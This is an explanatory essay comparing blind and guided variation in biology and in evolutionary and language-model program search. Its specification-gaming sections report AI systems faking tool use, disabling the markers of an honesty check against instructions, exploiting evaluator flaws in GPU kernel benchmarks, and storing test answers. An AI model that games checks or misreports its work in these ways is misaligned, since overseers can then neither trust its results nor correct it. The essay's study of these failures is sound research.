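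Luria and Delbrück grew many small cultures separately, each from a few cells, then spread each one on a dish covered with virus and counted the colonies that grew. If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant at the same moment, so the counts should be fairly similar, with a variance about equal to their mean. If mutations happen while the cultures are growing, the count depends heavily on when they happen. A mutation at the last cell division leaves one resistant cell, while one seven divisions earlier leaves 128. Most cultures should then have few survivors or none, and an occasional culture a great many.

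In one experiment with 20 cultures, 11 produced no resistant colonies, while one produced 107 and another 64. The mean was about 11 and the variance about 700. Ten samples from a single culture, taken as a check, had counts ranging only from 13 to 26. The much larger variation between cultures means the resistant cells must have mutated before they met the virus.

This doesn't rule out directed mutation everywhere, because the virus kills so quickly that a cell would have had little time to respond. In 1988, John Cairns and colleagues reported that starving bacteria seemed to acquire the particular mutations they needed. Kronfeldner cites a 1995 review by Paul Sniegowski and Richard Lenski that explains such cases without directed mutation, and describes a broad consensus among biologists that mutation is undirected.

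### From random steps to computed ones

Evolutionary searches use several kinds of variation, some of which are not blind. The table orders them roughly by how much information about the current task goes into each change.

| Kind of variation | What shapes a change | Use of current scores |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mutation, as in flipping random bits | Chance alone | None |
| Biased mutation, as in DNA | Chance, chemistry and the results of past selection | None |
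| Evolution strategy | The scores of many random trials | An estimate of which direction is uphill |
| Gradient descent | The slope of the score | An exact calculation of which direction is uphill |
| Language model's edit | Training data, the task, earlier programs and their scores | Whatever the model can infer from the prompt |

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel described evolution strategies in the 1970s. The method suits anything that consists of a list of numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network. Call the list θ and the score of a network with those parameters R(θ). An evolution strategy makes N copies, adds random noise to each, scores them all, and computes

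θ_new = θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ R_n ε_n

where ε_n is the noise for copy n, σ sets the size of the noise, R_n is the score of that copy and α sets the size of the step. Noise that led to a high score gets a large weight in the sum, so the parameters move in that direction.

Suppose a single parameter θ is at 1 and the score is −(θ − 3)², which is highest at θ = 3. With σ = 0.1, noise of +1 and −1 produces copies at 1.1 and 0.9, which score −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.80. Dividing by Nσ = 0.2 gives 4.0, the same slope that calculus gives. With α = 0.1, the parameter moves from 1 to 1.4.

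Each trial here was blind, but the step was guided, because it was computed from the trials' scores. The step also breaks Campbell's rule against using the direction of an error. In practice, engineers first subtract the average score, so a copy that scores below average moves the parameters in the direction opposite to its own mutation. Natural selection has no equivalent, because an unfit animal's early death makes its genes rarer but doesn't produce animals with the opposite mutations.

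Gradient descent calculates the slope of the score for every parameter at once, without testing changes by trial. It does this by working backwards through the network, a procedure called backpropagation, and then adjusts the parameters in the direction that improves the score. This only works if the score changes smoothly as the parameters change.

Ordinary mutation and selection can approximate gradient descent. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a single network with a loss U, a score where lower is better. At each step, every parameter receives a random change of typical size σ. The new network replaces the old one if the loss falls, but only with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU, where β sets how strict the rule is. They proved that with very small mutations, the parameters follow gradient descent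 plus random noise, with an average move of −(βσ²/2) times the slope.

An example with one parameter shows why. Suppose the slope is 2, β = 1, and mutations add or subtract 0.1 with equal chance. A downhill step always survives. An uphill step raises the loss by 0.2 and survives with probability e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. The average move is 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.1 = −0.009, close to the −0.010 that the formula predicts. Each step is mostly noise, since it is about ten times as large as the average drift. But over many steps the noise partly cancels out, while the drift adds up. If the slope stays the same, the two are about equal after 100 steps, and the drift is larger after that.

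At its strictest, the rule never accepts a worse network. The average path then still follows the gradient's direction, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The paper's simulations show that the correspondence also holds for mutations of ordinary size, in shallow and deep networks.

So blind variation and selection can together produce a path that looks computed, and the path alone isn't enough to tell how the variants arose. But the proof covers only a single network whose parameters change slightly. Populations of networks that exchange information don't reduce to simple gradient descent, and neither do mutations that rearrange a network's structure. The proof also doesn't cover computer programs, because an edit to a line of code can't be made arbitrarily small.

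CuriousApe11 (2023), in the forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, objects to using gradient descent as a model of animal evolution because it adjusts the parameters of a learner that engineers have already designed, while natural selection produced the learner itself, including the brain's structure and its rules for learning. One reply suggests that swimming bacteria are a closer match for gradient descent. *E. coli* tumbles to face a random direction, then swims straight for longer if conditions are improving, and so drifts towards food.

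Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used an evolution strategy to tune language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most researchers had assumed that the method couldn't handle models with billions of parameters. Each step used only 30 randomly altered copies of the model, where earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. The researchers compared the method with reinforcement learning, which has a model produce many answers, instead of varying the model itself, and makes the rewarded answers more likely. The task was an arithmetic puzzle, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (100 × (6 + 3) + 50). On one model with 3 billion parameters, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 10.0 per cent to 60.5 per cent, against 32.5 per cent for the best version of reinforcement learning. The evolution strategy scored higher on all seven models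 tested, using the same settings for each, even though the researchers had searched for good reinforcement learning settings for each model.

Later results are more mixed. *DART-ES* (2026) compares the methods on school mathematics problems, where a standard evolution strategy averaged 72.07 per cent and reinforcement learning 73.26. An improved evolution strategy scored only slightly higher, at 73.53, but used 21 to 51 per cent less memory. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) finds that evolution strategies help models solve more problems when they get several attempts. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a serious side effect in which models lose abilities they had before the tuning.

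### Mutation that looks guided

Mutation in biology can also be concentrated in particular genes. When an infection begins, some of the immune system's B cells start mutating their antibody genes at roughly a million times the normal rate, a process called somatic hypermutation. An enzyme damages the DNA of those genes in particular, and it hits some sequences much more often than others, including ones that code for the part of the antibody that binds to the germ. Cells whose antibodies bind better are more likely to survive and multiply, so the antibodies improve over a few weeks.

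The body therefore controls when and where mutation speeds up. But nothing directs the enzyme toward the changes that would help against this particular germ, and most changes do nothing or make the antibody worse. Hypermutation fails one of Campbell's conditions and meets another. The mutations aren't independent of the environment, because the infection triggers them, but a change is no more likely to occur because it would help. Hypermutation is therefore blind by the biologists' definition, although natural selection has restricted it to the genes where a helpful change is valuable.

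*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a harder case. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* can switch by mutation between making cellulose and not making it. Cells that make cellulose form a mat on the surface of the liquid. Once there is a mat, cells that don't make cellulose do better, until they use up the oxygen and mat-formers do better again. The researchers made lineages evolve back and forth between the two forms. Each round started from a single cell, so the next form had to arise by a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce it in time, the lineage went extinct and a copy of a surviving one replaced it.

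There were four groups of eight lineages. One group died out, and in two others the winning lineages had defective DNA repair, which raised their mutation rate across the genome at least 300-fold. The remaining group went through 80 switches in about two years of growth, and most of its switches came to depend on a stretch of seven DNA letters, GGTGCCC, in one gene. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so an extra copy of the seven garbles everything after it. The gene stops working and the cell makes cellulose. Removing the extra copy restores the gene.

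Repeated sequences make the copying machinery slip, which adds or removes repeats. With five extra copies, such mutations in this gene were about 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate in the rest of the genome hardly changed. As the mechanism spread, the extinction rate fell from 26 per cent of lineages per switch to 10 per cent. In a stricter version of the experiment, where lineages had only 24 hours to switch, some accumulated as many as 16 extra copies.

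Before the repeats spread, the gene had collected 24 mutations, each of which survived because it produced the form that the cells needed at the time. Several of them also happened to make the cell read the gene more often, eventually 30 times as often, which made slips more likely. Selection among lineages then favoured those in which slips happened easily. The Max Planck Society's summary, *Adaptation with foresight*, more or less calls this foresight, although the history is more ordinary and the summary quotes Rainey as saying only that evolution can gain "what appears to be" foresight.

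The resulting variation is blind in Futuyma's sense, because nothing in the mechanism detects whether a switch would help now. If the experimenters stopped alternating the conditions, the gene would keep flipping and most of the flips would do harm. The variation is also guided, because helpful changes are far more likely than they would be in an ordinary genome, but this guidance comes from past selection. Kronfeldner distinguishes biases left by earlier selection from cases where the present environment makes the useful variant more likely, and counts only the present environment's influence as direction. The inherited biases are useful as long as the future resembles the past. Barnett and colleagues concede that their conditions were contrived, with selection among lineages strictly enforced, but they argue that disease-causing bacteria face something similar each time they have to get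 past an immune system. Many of those bacteria do have mutation-prone repeats like these.

### What a language model adds, and what it leaves out

A language model's edits get both kinds of guidance. Training on large amounts of code makes some changes more likely than others before the search begins, much as the bacteria's history did for the repeats. The prompt then adds information about the present task. If it shows that a program is losing points because two circles overlap, an edit that separates them becomes more likely because it would help, which makes it directed variation by Sober's test.

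Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied what training contributes by itself. They had a language model edit a program, then edit the result, and so on for 300 edits. Edits were not scored or selected, and each one started from the last valid program, regardless of its quality. If a model returned something invalid, it got several chances to fix it.

The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a tiny language with conditionals, loops, sequences, three logical operators, four tests (such as whether there is a wall in some direction) and four actions (such as moving forward). The researchers also recorded each program's skeleton, which keeps the structure and blanks out the details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, turn right, otherwise do nothing" are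 different programs with the same skeleton.

The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. The researchers had ChatGPT word the instruction for each edit in 50 ways and tried each wording on three starting programs, which made 150 chains. For comparison, they ran 150 chains with a classical operator from genetic programming, which replaces a random part of the program with random code.

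The classical chains visited about 270 different programs and 143 different skeletons on average. The median language-model chain visited about 10 skeletons. In 87 per cent of the model's chains, the total was below 20, so over 93 per cent of the edits in those chains returned to a skeleton the chain had already visited. Most of the model's chains found new programs for the first 50 to 100 edits and then largely stopped, and some eventually alternated between the same two programs.

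The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Gurkan and colleagues picked four wordings from across the range and ran 30 more chains with each.

| Source of edits | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
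| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement of code | about 270 | about 143 |

This is partly because the model follows instructions. A model that leaves a program's structure alone when asked for a small mutation is doing what the prompt said, whereas the classical operator can replace most of a program in one step. But this doesn't explain why chains returned to the same programs, and prompts that seemed to mean the same thing sometimes gave very different results.

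Variety also depended on the model. Of the seven tested, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and one skeleton in 300 edits, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more than the classical operator. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. The ranking of models is uncertain, however, because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain.

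Model edits are better informed than random ones, but by default they explore a narrower range of programs. If a random edit improves a program once in 1,000 tries and a model's edit once in 20, the model will find the next small improvement 50 times as fast. However, if the best solution needs a structure that the model never suggests, a search that relies on the model will never find it. Random mutation wastes nearly all its tries, but it might eventually find that solution because it rules out almost nothing.

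It is unclear how far this carries over to real searches. A model has seen far more Python than it has of a made-up language for grid agents, which could give it a wider range of structures to draw on or make it more likely to repeat familiar ones. Gurkan and colleagues also compared only the text of programs, and swapping "left" for "right" leaves a program's skeleton the same but can send the agent somewhere else. An ordinary search prompt also contains scores and other programs, either of which might lead the model to write more varied programs.

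Gurkan and colleagues tried only different wordings, models and reasoning as remedies. They didn't test selection or any of the methods real systems use to keep populations diverse, such as islands and rejecting near-duplicates. Because the effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict, they suggest running a chain without selection before the real search, to see whether the prompt keeps producing new structures.

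More variety doesn't always help a search, though. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, including planning routes and packing bins. The novelty of a model's suggestions did not predict how good its final result was. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions, and novelty helped only in searches that had already concentrated. Without the evolutionary search, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the much smaller Mistral 7B did about equally well at planning a route through 60 cities. In the search, Gemini's routes kept improving, while Mistral kept producing novel routes that were no better.

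Arithmetic partly explains the finding about frequent improvements, because a search's final score is its starting score plus all its improvements. It doesn't explain the finding about novelty, which suggests that a narrow range does little harm while improvements are still close by. But these searches lasted only 30 generations of ten edits each, and the hill climbing that Lange and colleagues tried on the circle-packing puzzle also did well early on before it stalled.

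## Selection by a score and selection by survival

In most evolutionary searches, a score that somebody defined before the search began determines which variants leave descendants. A pigeon breeder chooses birds by eye and may want something different next year. In the wild, some animals leave more offspring than others without anybody choosing them. Lewontin's conditions can hold in all three settings, but different traits spread in each.

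### Darwin's scale

*The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026) explains that Darwin put selection by people and selection in the wild on one scale. At one end is methodical selection, in which a breeder picks parents to reach a goal. At the other end is natural selection. Unconscious selection, in which people's choices change a breed without anyone intending it, lies between them. Darwin's example in *On the Origin of Species* is two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners started from the same stock and kept it pure for more than fifty years, yet the flocks ended up looking like different varieties.

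An evolutionary search belongs at the methodical end, and it applies its criterion more strictly than any breeder does. Someone breeding dogs for speed can still reject a fast dog that bites. An evaluator that measures only speed will keep giving that dog a high score until somebody stops the search and rewrites the evaluator.

Selection can be natural even when it runs on a computer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments in which small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory. There is no target or explicit score, and programs that copy themselves faster become more common. Researchers use these experiments to study evolution, not to design anything.

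Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently, thought that evidence from domestic breeds could not show how new species arise. In *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024), the roboticist Alan Winfield raises a related worry about evolutionary robotics, which uses evolutionary algorithms to design robots. He argues that the field models artificial selection, and he calls the process "robot husbandry". In one of his examples, John Long's team studied why early fish evolved backbones by breeding swimming robots with tails of varying stiffness. The team rewarded robots that reached a light quickly, circled it closely, swam fast and wobbled little. The results supported the idea that a stiffer body improves swimming, but they couldn't show what conditions would make a backbone evolve, because the researchers had already decided to reward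 good swimming.

### Fitness that depends on the neighbours

Suppose a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so males average 8 offspring each and females average 2. Parents who have mostly sons will therefore have more grandchildren than parents who have mostly daughters. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it spreads until the sexes are about equally common. In a population with 80 males and 20 females, parents who have mostly daughters will have more grandchildren. Whether a tendency to have sons is an advantage therefore depends on the sex ratio of the population.

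Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. Lehman and colleagues list it among the forces that make evolution produce variety, since a trait that helps its carriers only when it is rare can't spread through the whole population.

Organisms also change the conditions they live in, which biologists call niche construction. The mat-forming bacteria in Barnett and colleagues' experiment did this when their mat created an opening for cells that don't make cellulose. Winfield thinks evolutionary robotics almost certainly can't model niche construction, because its test arenas are too simple and usually stay the same.

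A circle packing that scores 2.63, by contrast, gets that score whatever else is in the archive. Other programs do affect its chance of becoming a parent, because many selection rules use ranks or compare scores with the median, but they do not change which of two packings scores higher. A packing also does not alter the square that later packings have to fit into.

Designers can make scores depend on neighbours. Winfield describes an experiment by Markus Waibel and colleagues in which teams of ten robots collected tokens. One robot could push a small token alone, but a large one took several robots. Robots in unrelated teams evolved to push small tokens, which gave each of them the best score. Robots in teams of close relatives evolved to help with the large ones, even though this lowered their own scores. Each robot's success depended on its teammates, although people still set the scoring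 rules.

A fixed evaluator makes progress easy to measure, because scores from round 1 and round 900 are directly comparable. But any flaw also remains until somebody rewrites the evaluator. In nature, when a predator relies on one trick, the surviving prey tend to be those that the trick doesn't work on, which favors predators that hunt in other ways.

### Why a score selects for whatever raises it

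A search can therefore end with a program that scores well and is useless. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking. The argument for expecting it has four premises:

1. Candidates with higher scores become parents more often.
2. Some possible candidates score well without doing what the designer of the score wanted.
3. The source of variation produces some of these candidates, and they outscore the genuine ones found so far.
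4. Nothing else in the search removes them.

If all four hold, the gaming candidates will tend to take over, and later rounds will refine whatever earned them their scores. This doesn't require intent, because a random mutation that exploits a flaw spreads just as a deliberate one does.

The first premise is part of the definition of an evolutionary search, and the fourth depends on what safeguards people add. The second does not always hold, because in circle packing the evaluator checks exactly what people want. So does software that checks a formal proof, provided the theorem is stated correctly. A test suite is different because it covers only a few of the situations in which people will use the program. On the third premise, Lehman and colleagues observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the intended task, which makes the loophole easier to find.

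"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" collects 32 anecdotes from researchers. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or a snake-like crawl. Instead, they became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them fast enough to score well, and some added a somersault. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

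Fixing one flaw in a score can expose another. Peter Krcah bred similar creatures for jumping and scored them by how high their centre of gravity got, which sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. The next winners had a heavy head on a long pole. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, and some scored nearly ten times better without jumping.

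GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, their tests checked that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, after which the evaluator gave every candidate a perfect score. This is a rare case of niche construction in an evolutionary search, because one program changed the conditions for the whole population.

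Charles Ofria's experiment combined survival with a breeder's test. His digital organisms copied themselves, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Some tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so many passed the test by luck. Ofria finally succeeded by monitoring replication along each lineage in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

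In rice fields weeded by hand, a form of barnyard grass has come to look much like young rice, because farmers pulled up the plants they could recognize as weeds. The grass was under natural selection throughout, and the farmers' weeding was part of its environment.

Anecdotes can't show how common gaming is. The organizers chose these from 90 submissions to a call for surprising stories, so searches that went as planned were unlikely to be included. Experiments with language models provide some rates of gaming.

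### Faulty speedups

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used a language model and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. According to Import AI (2025), the company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI conceded this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

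The company's researchers later studied the problem in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel problems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Individual fake kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. Some tasks contained redundant operations that a kernel could skip, and others had outputs that barely changed with the input. Every task used a single input configuration, so a kernel could pass without working on any other.

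In response, Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests kernels on varied inputs and starting states and times them in several ways. They also had language models pick the four most promising proposals from each batch of eight to test on real hardware. These models judged correctness with 73 to 82 per cent accuracy, depending on the type of error, so they help but can't replace the hardware tests.

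Other researchers now also screen the winners. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel listed as correct. If a review classed it as gaming, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. This review restores a judgement like a breeder's after selection by score.

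The same problems occur outside evolutionary search. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists similar fakes from reinforcement learning, including kernels that run but whose results the program ignores. Strong optimization against a flawed measure causes such fakes, with or without a population.

### An agent that disabled a check on its honesty

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an evolutionary search over agents that rewrite their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, noticed that the language model behind the agents sometimes faked tool use. For example, it would write that it had run a set of tests and they had all passed, when it had run nothing. To fix this with the search, the researchers gave each agent a score from 0 to 2 for not faking tool use and for actually using its tools. The agent's software added special markers to its records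 of real tool calls, and the evaluator detected fakes by checking whether those markers appeared in the model's own text.

One agent reached a score of 1.67 with real improvements, such as removing made-up tool calls from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites, but without fixing the underlying problem. It had removed the markers that the evaluator needed to detect faking, despite instructions to leave them alone.

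It's unclear whether the model meant to evade the check. The researchers had hidden the checking code from it, and the comments in the new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format for records. The change may have been ordinary tidying that happened to stop the check from working, but it would have led to a better score whether or not the evasion was deliberate.

Hiding the checking code did help. Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score in this way more often when they could see that code. They caught the agent with the perfect score because the archive preserves every change in a lineage for people to inspect. They also ran all the agents in isolated environments with time limits. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* acknowledges that this case was easy to detect and that preventing such attempts needs more work.

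### Hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured gaming on 30 large programming tasks as the gap between agents' pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The visible tests checked individual features, while the hidden tests combined the same features as a real user might.

On one task, writing a compiler for the C language, a single search produced both a real compiler and a fake.

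| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Real compiler, 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers, 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

The agent had used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in the table. The search used only the visible scores, so it selected the table. All four premises held, and a working alternative was available in the same run.

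Such blatant fakes were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately, and the features failed when combined. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which overstates the cheating because some programs were merely unfinished. But the search had no way to distinguish unfinished programs from finished ones either.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap. An earlier study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, found that the share of runs with gains only on the visible measure rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. Adding visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

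Selecting on hidden scores looks more promising. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, ran a search that rewrote a research agent. The agent saw one set of scores while it worked, and the search kept or rejected each rewrite according to results on data the agent couldn't see. On kernel problems not used in the search, the original agent gamed 55 per cent and the final one 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that people had developed over two years. There were only 38 test cases, so the final agent gamed about nine fewer than the original, and the rewritten agents all came from one run.

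The final agent had also repaired a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent fixed the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair probably also raised the agent's grade, so selection by score would favour it even if that selection did not reward honesty. An agent that can repair its own evaluation may also be able to damage it.

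### Can an organism cheat natural selection?

People often reply that nothing like this could happen in nature. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Darwin AI Ward* contrasts the Darwin Gödel Machine with biological evolution, which it calls "ruthlessly honest" because an animal that can't catch fish starves, whatever it believes about its fishing. More exactly, a score stands in for something else that people want, whereas natural selection's only criterion is leaving descendants, which doesn't stand in for anything else.

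Natural selection can't be cheated in this way, but that doesn't make it stricter. The table of stored answers passed 97 per cent of the visible tests, so it was a legitimate winner by the search's own criterion. It was a cheat only because people wanted a compiler, and nobody is behind natural selection wanting something more. Organisms deceive one another all the time, and this often benefits the deceiver. Birds of other species, for example, feed a cuckoo chick as if it were their own.

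Selfish genetic elements are a harder case. Normally, a gene variant on one of a pair of chromosomes reaches half of an animal's offspring. House mice sometimes carry a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype, which harms sperm that lack it and so can reach 90 per cent or more of a male's offspring. Suppose that carrying it costs a male a fifth of his young. For every young mouse that a normal male would have fathered, he passes on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 copies, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary variant. While it is rare, the t haplotype can spread through males even though each of them has fewer young because of it. (It doesn't take over completely, partly because males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.)

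The t haplotype looks like a cheat if we count the descendants of mice, but it has simply done well if we count copies of genes. The reply therefore holds only if we change whose descendants we count, and selection by survival does not guarantee that organisms will work better.

Sexual desire evolved because people who had it tended to leave more descendants. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having children, but natural selection still depends on how many descendants they leave. If inherited differences affect how many children people have when contraception is available, the variants that lead to more children will spread.

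Contraception separates a motive from the result that once led selection to favour it. The table of stored answers scored highly but failed its users, whereas people who use contraception may get exactly what they want while their fitness falls. The same separation could occur in an evolved AI agent if it came to pursue something that accompanied high scores during the search but not afterwards. Even an evaluator with no loopholes might miss this, because the agent would actually have done the task during testing.

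## Cumulative selection: how much many generations add

A search that writes a thousand programs and keeps the best one has selected once. In cumulative selection, each round starts from the survivors of the last, so small gains add up. Biologists use this to explain how blind mutation can lead to an eye, which no single round of mutation would produce. It's less obvious that AI systems need it, because a language model can often write a good program on its first try.

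Richard Dawkins gave the standard illustration in his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. His target was a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 (about 10^40) strings of that length, so typing at random would effectively never produce the phrase. Dawkins's program started with one random string, made many copies with occasional random errors, and then repeated the process with the copy closest to the target. In its first run it reached the phrase after 43 generations.

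A simpler version of the program shows why cumulative selection takes fewer tries than random guessing. On each try, it replaces one randomly chosen character with a random symbol and keeps the change only if more characters are now correct. With m characters wrong, a change helps with probability m/28 × 1/27, or m/756. Improving a string that is half wrong takes 54 tries on average, and fixing the last character takes 756. Starting with 27 wrong characters, the program needs about 2,900 tries on average to correct them all. The best of 2,900 independent random strings would usually have only six correct characters, and the best of a million would usually have eight.

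Cumulative selection works here only because partly correct strings score higher. If the program checked only whether the phrase was complete, every incomplete string would score the same, and the search would again take about 10^40 tries. Dawkins also noted that the example is unrealistic because natural selection has no distant target. An AI system's search does have a fixed score, but nobody knows the answer in advance, and a program halfway to a solution may get no credit.

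### One large draw or many small ones

Suppose the scores of a model's programs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The best of 100 independent draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Drawing 100 times as many programs raises that to only about 3.9. The gain is small because high scores quickly become rare. About one draw in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 is more than four, and one in 3.5 million is more than five.

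Now suppose the search divides the same 10,000 draws into 100 rounds of 100. Each round draws from a bell curve of the same width, centred on the previous round's winner, and adds about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

| Draws in total | Best of one large round | Rounds of 100, each starting from the last winner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 25,000 |

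The last column greatly overstates the gain, because most edits to a good program make it worse. If the edits average two standard deviations below their parent, a round of 100 edits gains about 0.5, and 100 rounds gain about 50, which is still much more than 3.9. If they average three standard deviations below, only one round in eight finds any improvement. Scores on real problems also have an upper limit. No packing of 26 circles can score above 2.877, and when the first round gets close to the best possible answer, later rounds can add almost nothing.

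### Stepping stones

The biologist Richard Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing in separate flasks since 1988. The flasks contain a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and plenty of citrate, which they normally can't use when oxygen is present. In the fifteenth year, after roughly 31,000 generations, one population began to grow on the citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the citrate-eating bacteria came to dominate their flask, and that none of the other eleven populations had gained the ability after 30 years.

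Either the ability to use citrate took a single, extremely rare mutation, or earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve. Lenski's group could test this because it freezes a sample from each flask every 500 generations and can revive it later, as National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* describes. In a 2008 paper, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted the population from samples of different ages. They found no citrate users among more than eight trillion cells of the original ancestor. Samples from generation 20,000 onwards were significantly more likely to produce them, so some earlier mutation must have made the ability easier to evolve. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) stresses that this explanation differs from several lucky mutations happening at once.

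Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the ability depends so heavily on history. They defend a 2016 study, published with Dustin Van Hofwegen, in which they grew ordinary *E. coli* with citrate as almost the only food and isolated 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations. The step is evidently much easier when the first, weak version of the ability brings a large advantage. In Lenski's flasks, that version had to compete with other mutations that improved growth on glucose, and Leon and colleagues argue that it could succeed only once that competition had died down. So the long delay was partly due to which mutations the environment favored.

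Lenski had already tested the effect of rewards directly in Avida, software that runs self-copying programs like the ones in Ofria's experiment. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues gave extra processor time to programs that performed logic functions on pairs of numbers. The hardest function compares two binary numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest one.

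The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by one or two mutations, but the function also depended on many earlier mutations accumulated since the original ancestor. No particular simpler function was essential, so populations could reach the complex one by different routes. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* also reports that some of these mutations were harmful when they first appeared. A search that keeps only its best program would have discarded them, which is an argument for keeping an archive of programs, as AlphaEvolve does.

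### Independent samples against evolution

The ancestor in Avida could only copy itself, while a language model has been trained on a great deal of code about packing and scheduling. Its first attempt may be as good as what a blind search would reach only after thousands of generations. To measure what later generations add, researchers can compare the evolutionary search with the same model given the same budget but starting from scratch on every attempt.

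Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this for nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods, all using Gemini 2.5 models and $20 per problem. Independent sampling sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program. In sequential sampling, the model writes 20 programs, then sees three random ones that ran successfully and writes another 20, for up to ten rounds before starting afresh. The model sees the scores of those three programs, but the method doesn't use scores to choose them.

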